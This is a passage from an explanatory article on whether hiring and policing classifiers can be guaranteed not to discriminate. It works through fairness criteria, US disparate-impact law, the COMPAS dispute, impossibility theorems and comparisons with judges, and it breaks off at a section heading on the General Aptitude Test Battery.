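# Can a learning system be guaranteed never to discriminate in hiring or policing?

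## What a guarantee against discrimination would mean

Employers and police forces use systems that learn from past records to score, rank or identify people. An employer may use one to sort job applications, and a police force may use one to estimate who will reoffend or to match a face against a watchlist. People have long disputed whether such systems discriminate against protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A harder question is whether anyone can guarantee that a given system never will.

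The question has no answer until "discriminate" and "guarantee" are defined. "Discriminate" has several definitions in statistics and in law, and a system can discriminate under one but not another. "Guarantee" can mean anything from a count of last year's decisions to a promise about every person the system will ever score.

### From records to decisions

Many of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort people into classes such as "interview" and "reject". A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record holds facts about a person (years of experience, test results, prior arrests) and a label, the recorded outcome that the system has to predict. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that calculates a numerical score from the facts. If seven in ten past employees with a certain profile did well in the job, an accurate score for a new applicant with that profile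 is 0.7.

To turn the score into a decision, the employer picks a threshold, say 0.6, and interviews everyone above it. A higher threshold excludes more unsuited applicants but also more suited ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, which cannot be determined from the data.

The label may also differ from the outcome people care about. An employer looking for good workers relies on supervisors' ratings, and police trying to learn who commits crimes rely on arrest records, even though many crimes never lead to an arrest. Any fairness figure calculated from the label has the same faults.

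Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that someone later finds out which of them would have done it well. (Real employers seldom learn this about the people they reject.) The system makes the following decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job, selected | 40 | 16 |
| Suited to the job, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unsuited, selected | 10 | 16 |
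| Unsuited, rejected | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here suitability for the job: 50% in A and 20% in B.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects: 50% in A and 32% in B.
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuited people whom the system selects: 10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B, so 20% in both.
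- The false negative rate is the share of suited people whom the system rejects: 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, again 20% in both.
- The positive predictive value is the share of selected people who turn out to be suited: 40 of 50 in A, or 80%, and 16 of 32 in B, or 50%.

In hiring, a "positive" result favors the applicant, and a false negative denies a suitable applicant the job. In policing, a positive usually means the system has flagged someone as a risk or a suspect, so the harmful error is a false positive.

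### Three families of fairness criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, most of them relatives of three.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or independence, require the system to select the same proportion of each group. The rates in the table, 50% and 32%, fail this test. The criterion doesn't use labels, so bad labels can't corrupt it, but it also doesn't constrain which members of each group are selected. An employer could choose carefully among A's applicants, pick B's at random, and still take the same proportion of each. The B recruits would then do worse on average, and the employer's records would seem to count against their group.

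Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds or separation, require every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The figures in the table meet this requirement. A suited applicant from either A or B has a 20% risk of rejection.

But unequal error rates can arise without unequal treatment. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) repeats an example by Grant in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend and 10% of amateurs do. Suppose a system flags every professional and no amateur. In a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, 19 people do not reoffend, and the system flags 10 of them, so the false positive rate is 53%. The false negative rate is 1%. In a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, the false positive rate is 1% and the false negative rate is 53%. The system applies the same rule to both groups, and their error rates differ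 because they have different proportions of professionals and amateurs. The review concludes that when base rates differ, one cannot tell from error rates alone whether the data were biased.

Meeting the criterion also affects each group's share of the selections. In the table, group B supplies 20 of the 70 suited applicants (29%) but 32 of the 82 selected (39%). *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves that the group with the lower base rate always makes up a larger share of the people selected than of the suited people if error rates are equal across groups and the system makes some mistakes of both kinds in each group. Whether this is a fault or a merit depends on what one thinks selection is for.

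The third family concerns what a score means. Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, 70% of people with a score of 70% have the outcome. An employer can then read a score the same way for everyone. People often confuse calibration with a related condition, equal positive predictive value. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* shows the difference with a worked example, which can be adapted to the table here. Suppose selected applicants in A have a score of 0.80 and rejected ones 0.20, while selected applicants in B have a score of 0.50 and rejected ones 0.06. Each score then matches the share of its holders who are suited, so the scores are calibrated in both groups, and a single threshold of 0.3 reproduces every decision in the table. Yet the positive predictive values differ, because 80% of the people selected from A are suited, compared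 with only 50% of those selected from B. The example also combines calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions, but this requires a coincidence that will hardly ever occur in real data.

When base rates differ between groups, a system cannot have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

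### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on workplace discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring system that set a higher threshold for women than for men would clearly be disparate treatment.

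Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court has called such practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. The gap between 50% and 32% in the table would therefore only begin a claim. The later steps depend on facts about the job and other selection methods, which a table of decisions doesn't contain. The opinion also argues that the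 established federal reading of the doctrine is unconstitutional. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face such claims, because the opinion does not have the force of law.

Title VII covers employment. A person who challenges a police system under the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee has to trace the disparity to a discriminatory purpose. As the Office of Legal Counsel notes, the Supreme Court has held that a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects one race more than another. The same disparity could therefore support a claim against an employer but be insufficient in a constitutional case against a police force.

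The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for disparate impact based on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For B in the table, the ratio is 32/50, or 0.64. Under federal guidelines, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other enforcement agencies generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers (EEOC, 2024). Even a procedure that clearly fails the rule is not discriminatory under the guidelines if the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. A proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

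Equal outcomes do not rule out unequal treatment either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group through one piece of information and penalizes it through another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates match. Deleting the protected trait from the data does not prevent this, because other permitted information can act as a proxy, letting a system partly infer the trait. Ferrara proposes computing how much each fact contributed to each decision, then training a second classifier to predict people's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This standard is stricter than the legal one. A model that used only a typing test could fail it if two groups typed at different speeds.

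### Four strengths of guarantee

Whichever definition one picks, a promise to meet it can cover more or fewer people.

The weakest guarantee covers only the training data. Anyone can check it by counting, and a developer can often make it true by adjusting the system. For example, lowering the threshold for group B until 50 of its applicants passed would exactly equalize the selection rates in the table, though it would treat applicants differently by group. It would also give little assurance of equal rates among the next 200 applicants.

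A stronger guarantee applies, with high probability, to the wider population from which the data came. It is written Pr(gap > ε) ≤ δ, where the gap is the true difference between the groups, ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If δ is 5% and many developers follow the procedure, each with fresh data, no more than about one in twenty will get a system that exceeds the limit. The proof needs assumptions, usually that the records are independent draws from the same population on which the system will be used.

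An audit also needs data on many people. The table shows an 18-point gap in selection rates, but with 100 applicants in each group, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. With 10,000 in each group, it shrinks to 1.3 points. The margin grows as auditors divide people into smaller groups, such as by race, sex and age together. Ferrara found that standard metrics with fixed cut-offs often flag disparities in small subgroups that are only noise, while missing real disparities in large ones. A subgroup's size limits how small a disparity a test can detect, so a clean result is little evidence against disparities smaller than that.

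A still stronger promise would hold after conditions change. Researchers use the term distribution shift for cases where the people or circumstances in use differ from those in the test. Suppose a new training scheme raises group B's base rate from 20% to 40%, while the system keeps its 20% error rates. It now selects 32 suited and 12 unsuited people from B, 44 in all. The impact ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.88, so the system now passes the four-fifths rule, although the system itself has not changed. A shift in the other direction could likewise turn a pass into a failure. A developer can cover such changes only by stating in advance which ones the promise includes.

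Taken literally, a guarantee that a system will never discriminate covers every person it will ever judge. Group rates cannot provide that guarantee, because they are averages. In the table, the error rates are equal, but 14 suitable people were still rejected. One of them may have been rejected because of a proxy for race, and the averages would not show it. Testing cannot provide the guarantee either, because some future applicants will be unlike anyone in the records. The guarantee would have to follow from how the system works, as it does for a few very crude systems. For example, a program that rejects everybody will always select every group at the same rate, zero.

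### What a lottery equalizes

A lottery is another crude system. It gives each of the 200 applicants a 40% chance of selection, using no information about any of them. On average, it selects 40 people from each group, and in both A and B it selects 40% of the unsuited applicants and rejects 60% of the suited ones. The expected selection and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, and nobody is treated differently because of a protected trait.

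These equalities hold on average, not in every draw. With ten applicants per group, this even-handed lottery would fall below the four-fifths threshold in about two draws out of three. With 100 per group, it would do so in about one draw in five, and with 1,000, in fewer than one in 10,000. This is a good reason for the guidelines' exception for small numbers.

Lotteries may also explain why equal error rates appeal to people. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) imagines an organizer who knows exactly which men and women are below six feet tall and has to exclude some of them by lot. A fair lottery would give both sexes the same chance of exclusion, and the share excluded is the same ratio as a false positive rate. The paper argues that this resemblance is misleading. Everyone's height is known in the lottery, whereas a predictive system makes mistakes because the truth about each person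 is unknown.

The lottery cannot equalize the share of suitable people among those it picks from each group. About 20 of the 40 people picked from group A are suited to the job, compared with about 8 of the 40 from group B. If p is a group's base rate and s is the chance of selection, the positive predictive value is ps / (ps + (1 − p)s), which simplifies to p. It is therefore 50% in A and 20% in B, whatever chance of selection the organizer sets. Giving every applicant the overall average of 35% as a score would not help, because that number would be too low for A and too high for B. So even a system that has learned nothing and cannot tell the groups apart fails the third family of criteria whenever base rates differ.

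The operator could fix the calibration by giving everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 20%. Each score would be accurate for its group as a whole, but any threshold between the two would select everyone in A and no one in B.

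## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness criteria

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. The two sides disagreed mainly about how to measure fairness, and within a year researchers had proved that no realistic score could satisfy both measures.

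### What ProPublica found in Broward County

Most defendants who enter the jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. It covers prior arrests, criminal behavior among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality, according to the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). It does not ask about race. Most of its 137 items do not affect the risk score, according to Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*. Northpointe designed the score, which runs from 1 to 10, to predict whether the person will commit a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

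For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments from later stages, such as parole, and matched the rest to criminal records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly chosen cases. They counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Arrest is a flawed measure of reoffending, but both sides in the dispute relied on it.

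ProPublica had two years of follow-up data on 7,214 defendants. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in people with those scores. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged as medium or high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
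| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. Both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants, at least where a higher score led to harsher treatment.

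Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year datasets, which left them with too many people who reoffended. This inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

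### How Northpointe replied

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias, arguing mainly that COMPAS predictions were about equally reliable for both races. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so a judge could draw nearly the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

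Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low by counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rate was still higher for Black defendants (16%) than for white ones (5%). In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) checked the full range of thresholds on the same data. The positive predictive values for the two groups were about equal at ProPublica's threshold and all higher ones, but the error rates differed throughout.

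Northpointe's most serious complaint was that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied in two ways. One was to run a regression, a statistical model that compared defendants of the same age group, sex, criminal history and later conduct. In this model, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Questionnaire answers left out of the model could explain some of that difference, so the result does not prove that race itself raised anyone's score.

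ProPublica's other answer used the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders whom a test flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows that 59% of such white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of such Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, so the resulting odds also depend on the odds beforehand. Those were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants, or 1.06, and 966 to 1,488 for white ones, or 0.65. Multiplying by the likelihood ratios gives 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to the 63% and 59% in the table. If two groups start with different odds, a flag can indicate the same odds of reoffending for both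 only if their likelihood ratios differ. The likelihood ratio, which ProPublica chose because it seemed independent of base rates, therefore runs into the same conflict.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova expressed the conflict in one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

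The derivation needs only counting. In a group of N people, Np will reoffend, and the system flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so Np(1 − FNR) flags are correct. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, or Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in total. All of them fall on the N(1 − p) people who will not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by N(1 − p) gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

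Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The system flags 300 of them, and since these are 60% of all its flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the other group, 400 will reoffend. The system flags 240 of them and 160 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of about 27%. With these base rates, no change to the software can make the false positive rates equal while keeping the positive predictive value and false negative rate as they are.

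A designer could move the gap from the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If the second group also had a false positive rate of 40%, and its positive predictive value remained 0.6, its false negative rate would have to fall from 40% to 10%. People who were going to reoffend would then be less likely to be flagged if they were in the first group than if they were in the second.

By one calculation, base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County. If the white defendants' positive predictive value and false negative rate stay the same and only the base rate changes to that of Black defendants, the equation gives a false positive rate of 38%, up from 23%. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (72% against 52%). Some gap is unavoidable if predictions are to be equally reliable,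 but it didn't have to be this size, so Northpointe could not settle every question about COMPAS by pointing to base rates.

The example with two groups of 1,000 also meets another standard of fairness, because the number of people flagged in each group equals the number who will reoffend. Miconi (2017), in *The Impossibility of "Fairness"*, compared these two numbers in the COMPAS data. The tool flagged 59% of Black defendants, although 51% of all Black defendants reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% of all white defendants did. By this measure it was harsher on Black defendants. Miconi proved that if base rates differ and the predictor makes mistakes, the ratio of people flagged to reoffenders cannot be equal across groups when both error rates are equal, or when positive and negative predictions are both equally reliable across groups. The ratio can still be equal alongside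 one error rate and the reliability of one kind of prediction. In the example, the groups share the ratio, a false negative rate and a positive predictive value. They differ in their false positive rates and in the reliability of a low rating, which is correct for 60% of those who receive it in one group and 73% in the other.

The harm depends on what happens to people flagged as high risk. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which everyone with a high score gets a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, the gap of 21 points in Broward County would make penalties for Black non-reoffenders about two and a half months longer, on average, than for white ones. But when a program uses risk scores to decide who gets support,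 a false positive can be a benefit, and people who are not flagged may have the stronger complaint.

A court could choose equal error rates and accept that flags would be less reliable for one group. This usually means setting a different risk threshold for each race, which is openly unequal treatment. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) also found that separate thresholds reduce public safety, because the court releases some defendants who are riskier than others it detains. In the Broward County data, this reduction could be large.

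### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no predictions, but a risk score contains more information than a flag. One might hope that a well-designed score could avoid the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it cannot. They considered calibration within groups together with two other conditions:

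- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

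The proof begins with calibration. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3 and the score is calibrated, 30 of them reoffend. Their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Dividing the group's total by its size gives

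(1 − p)x + py = p.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. For a base rate of 50%, the equation becomes x + y = 1, and for a base rate of 40%, it becomes 3x + 2y = 2. Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy both, so everyone who will not reoffend must score zero and everyone who will must score one. If the base rates were equal, there would be only one equation, and many pairs of values would solve it.

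Neither exception helps much in practice. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a given score may still fail to meet them. The simplest score that meets them assigns everyone the base rate, so it cannot distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. COMPAS is also far from perfect prediction. ProPublica found that it correctly ranked two randomly chosen defendants by risk about 64% of the time.

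More records of the same kind would not remove the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the designer already knows exactly what share of people with each set of recorded facts will reoffend. The conflict remains because people with identical records go on to behave differently, so new facts that distinguished between them would help.

The theorem also holds approximately: a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How close turned out to matter, and later researchers have studied the question. The conflict is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to a dispute over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair.

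### Keeping calibration and one error rate

If a calibrated score cannot equalize both error rates across groups, it might still equalize one. In a prison or bail system, a designer might decide that false positives matter most, because they can keep people in jail who would have committed no crime. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out in *On Fairness and Calibration* when a calibrated score can equalize one error rate and what drawbacks this has.

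They define a false positive rate for scores as x, the average score of people who do not reoffend. The matching false negative rate is 1 − y, the average shortfall from a score of one among people who do. Rearranging the equation for calibrated scores gives

1 − y = [(1 − p) / p] × x.

In a group with a base rate of 50%, the false positive and false negative rates are equal. In a group with a base rate of 40%, the false negative rate is always 1.5 times the false positive rate. If the groups match on one rate, they must differ on the other, unless both rates are zero.

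Suppose the false positive rate, in this sense, is 0.35 in the 50% group and 0.25 in the 40% group, and nobody can find a better score for the first group. The only way to equalize the rates is to make the second group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of that group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 0.40, which keeps the scores calibrated. The designer would have to replace two-thirds of the group's scores to raise its false positive rate to 0.35. Its false negative rate would rise from 0.375 to 0.525 while the other group's stayed at 0.35, so the gap in false negative rates would grow from 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points.

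Few judges would accept a rule that randomly ignored some defendants' records. Pleiss and colleagues share this objection, but they prove that no calibrated alternative produces fewer errors unless the original scores can be improved. Another method might spread the additional errors more evenly within the group.

Withholding information makes scores less accurate, and sometimes it still can't equalize false positive rates. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group the group's base rate. For the 40% group, this produces a false positive rate of 0.40, so if the other group's rate were 0.42, withholding information could never close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem when they tried to equalize false positive rates in COMPAS data. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such a high average score that matching it would have required scores for white defendants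 that were less informative than giving them all the same number.

Pleiss and colleagues had better results in their other experiments. With heart disease data, they compared middle-aged and older patients by a weighted sum of both errors, counting a missed illness three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups already had similar totals, so equalizing them needed little change. With income data, they equalized false negative rates between men and women and kept the scores calibrated, but the gap in false positive rates grew. They advise practitioners in most cases to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and to look for better data on the group that the system predicts worst.

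### An accounting identity

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 show that at least one fairness criterion must fail, but they do not fully describe how large the failures have to be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives the exact total of these failures. It assumes only that the score is calibrated for the whole population, so the score may still be miscalibrated within each group.

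Their identity adds up two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of reoffending among people with the same score. Each difference has a weight, which is larger where there are many people and where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome,

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(group 1 | reoffends) − P(group 1 | does not reoffend)].

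MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. The expression in brackets is group 1's share of the reoffenders minus its share of the non-reoffenders. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

Two groups of equal size might have base rates of 50% and 40%. Group 1, the one with the higher rate, would then include 50 of every 90 people who reoffend (55.6%) and 50 of every 110 who do not (45.5%). The difference between these shares is 0.101. If the mean squared error is 0.21, the budget is 0.21 × 0.101, or about 0.021.

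That figure looks tiny because the weights add up to no more than a quarter. A budget of 0.021 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 percentage points. If the score is calibrated within both groups, people in group 1 will score roughly 8.5 points higher, on average, than people in group 2 who behave the same way, an imbalance like the one ProPublica complained about. If the designer removes that imbalance instead, people in group 1 will reoffend more often than people in group 2 with the same score, again by about 8.5 points. Members of group 2 could then complain that their scores exaggerate their risk compared with those of group 1.

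The 8.5 points follow from the average scores. Giving everyone the overall base rate of 45% would produce a mean squared error of 0.2475. A score with an error of 0.21 is only a little better, and people who reoffend score, on average, only 1 − 0.21/0.2475, or about 15 points, higher than people who do not. If people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups, Group 1's average score will be higher by 15% of 10 points, or 1.5 points, because its base rate is 10 points higher. But calibration within groups requires each group's average score to match its base rate, so the averages must differ by 10 points. The remaining 8.5 points must appear as imbalance, miscalibration or some of each.

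More accurate prediction shrinks the part of the 10-point difference between the groups that equal treatment by outcome doesn't explain. If the mean squared error fell by half, to 0.105, the average scores of people who reoffend and people who do not would be about 58 points apart. Equal treatment by outcome would then produce a difference of 5.8 points between the groups, leaving 4.2 points unexplained, and the budget would fall to about 0.011. With perfect prediction, the full 10 points would come from real differences in outcomes, and the budget would be zero.

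Elzayn and Goldin tested this by training several kinds of model on COMPAS data, using more and more of the available facts but never race. The total unfairness fell along with the error, close to the line that the identity predicts. Standard methods for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another. They also tended to make the models less accurate, which increased the total unfairness. A vendor who advertises a smaller gap on one criterion may therefore have widened the gap on another that the buyer has not checked.

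The identity measures net unfairness, so a small total does not mean that the score is fair. A gap that favors group 1 among reoffenders can cancel one that harms it among other people, so the total can be zero even when both gaps are substantial. The calculation also takes the labels as given, so a score that accurately predicts biased arrest records would have a small total.

### Approximate fairness and changing base rates

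Some researchers think the impossibility results have discouraged people more than they should. Bell, Bynum and Stoyanovich (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They show that if one allows small differences between groups, many models can meet criteria that are incompatible in their strict form. The previous example illustrates how this is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. With 8.5 points to distribute, a designer could subtract about two points from every score in group 1 and add about two to every score in group 2. Imbalance and miscalibration would each be a little over four points, so the score would pass a test that allowed five. It could not pass a test that allowed only one, however the designer divided the gap.

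The reply is strongest where base rates are similar and predictions are good. It is weaker for COMPAS, where base rates differ by 12 points and predictions are mediocre. Adjusting scores by group also raises the legal problem of disparate treatment. Still, even where exact equality cannot be guaranteed, it is often possible to guarantee that several measures will stay within five points of it.

The assumption of a yes-or-no outcome also matters. An employer may want to predict a graded outcome, such as sales or a performance rating. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which performance runs from 0 to 1 and the employer knows only whether each person is above or below one half, so it predicts 0.75 for everyone above and 0.25 for everyone below. If performance is unrelated to group membership within each half, the predictions are both calibrated and balanced, even though one group performs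 better on average and the predictions are far from perfect. The example requires a very neat arrangement of the data, and Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns under other plausible conditions.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates stay fixed. People may change their behavior when they know how a system will judge them and what the consequences will be. A heavier fine may lead more people to obey a rule, and a better reward may persuade more people to train for a job. In Penn and Patty's two-stage design, the institution first equalizes the error rates across groups, adding random noise to its decisions where necessary. It then adjusts the consequences of a decision for each group until the same proportion of each group complies. When both the error rates and the base rates are equal,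 the positive predictive values are equal too.

The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. If one group finds it harder to comply, the institution may have to offer its members a larger reward or threaten them with a larger penalty. A court that gave longer sentences to flagged defendants of one race in order to equalize statistics would plainly be discriminating. Penn and Patty acknowledge that their design can replace one form of unequal treatment with another. They also identify circumstances in which equal consequences are compatible with the other criteria. Their mathematical proof assumes that people respond to incentives in a predictable way, so it would help a bail court only to the extent that defendants do.

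### Whether the criteria are requirements of fairness

These results matter less if some of the criteria have little to do with fairness. Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria and concludes that a fair predictor need not satisfy any of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

His argument uses an imagined case in which everyone carries a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are divided at random between two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each coin as its score and predicts heads whenever that number is above one half. The algorithm seems perfectly fair, because nobody could make a better prediction and it ignores which room a person is in.

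Now suppose that one room contains 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while the other contains 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. On average, 10 of the 20 coins in each room will land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected false positive rate is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The share of people for whom the algorithm predicts heads also differs. If the algorithm is fair, then differences in these measures do not by themselves make a predictor unfair. The example of professional and amateur thieves supports the same conclusion for error rates, but Hedden's goes further because it works even when base rates are equal.

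The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive value concerns what to believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how to treat them. Deciding how to treat people involves choosing which mistakes are worse. If a court tolerates many false positives to avoid a few false negatives for one race, and does the reverse for another, it seems to care less about wrongly jailing members of the first. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate for each race. In Broward County this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

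Hedden's coin example is a reason for caution here too, because the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other even though the algorithm applies the same threshold to everyone and so makes the same trade between mistakes. But as Hedden notes, Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof. Hedden accepts that a violation of the other criteria may also be evidence. The remaining dispute is over how strong that evidence is when, unlike with the labeled coins, nobody knows each person's true risk.

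This uncertainty weakens any attempt to defend COMPAS with the coin example. The algorithm in that example uses all the relevant information correctly, whereas a commercial score uses only the limited set of answers its developer chose to include. If those answers predict behavior less well for one race, the score will make more mistakes about innocent people of that race, which a better questionnaire might have prevented. The tool would then be at fault, even if its scores were calibrated.

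Calibration is also too easy to satisfy to guarantee fairness, since giving everyone their group's base rate as a score achieves it. Hedden claims only that a fair predictor may have to be calibrated. He also separates predictions from decisions, since a court could use a perfectly fair prediction for an unjust purpose. Anti-discrimination law mostly concerns the decision.

### Algorithms compared with judges

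Courts that reject risk scores still face these conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem covers any way of assigning risk, whether by a program or a panel of people. Chouldechova's equation applies to any set of yes-or-no predictions, including a judge's. When base rates differ, an imperfect judge whose predictions are equally reliable for both races will have error rates that differ by race.

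It is therefore fairer to test an algorithm against the judges it would advise. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers made that comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail cases from New York City. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's criminal history, current charge and age.

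The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers dealt with this by using the fact that some judges released many more people than others, although they heard similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew how all these defendants had behaved after release, so they could compare the algorithm's results with the stricter judge's.

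In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced missed court appearances, which the paper counts as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. It could have made these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. These results assume that judges would follow the algorithm. In practice, judges can overrule a score, and may do so more readily for some defendants than for others.

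## The General Aptitude Test Battery and scoring applicants by race

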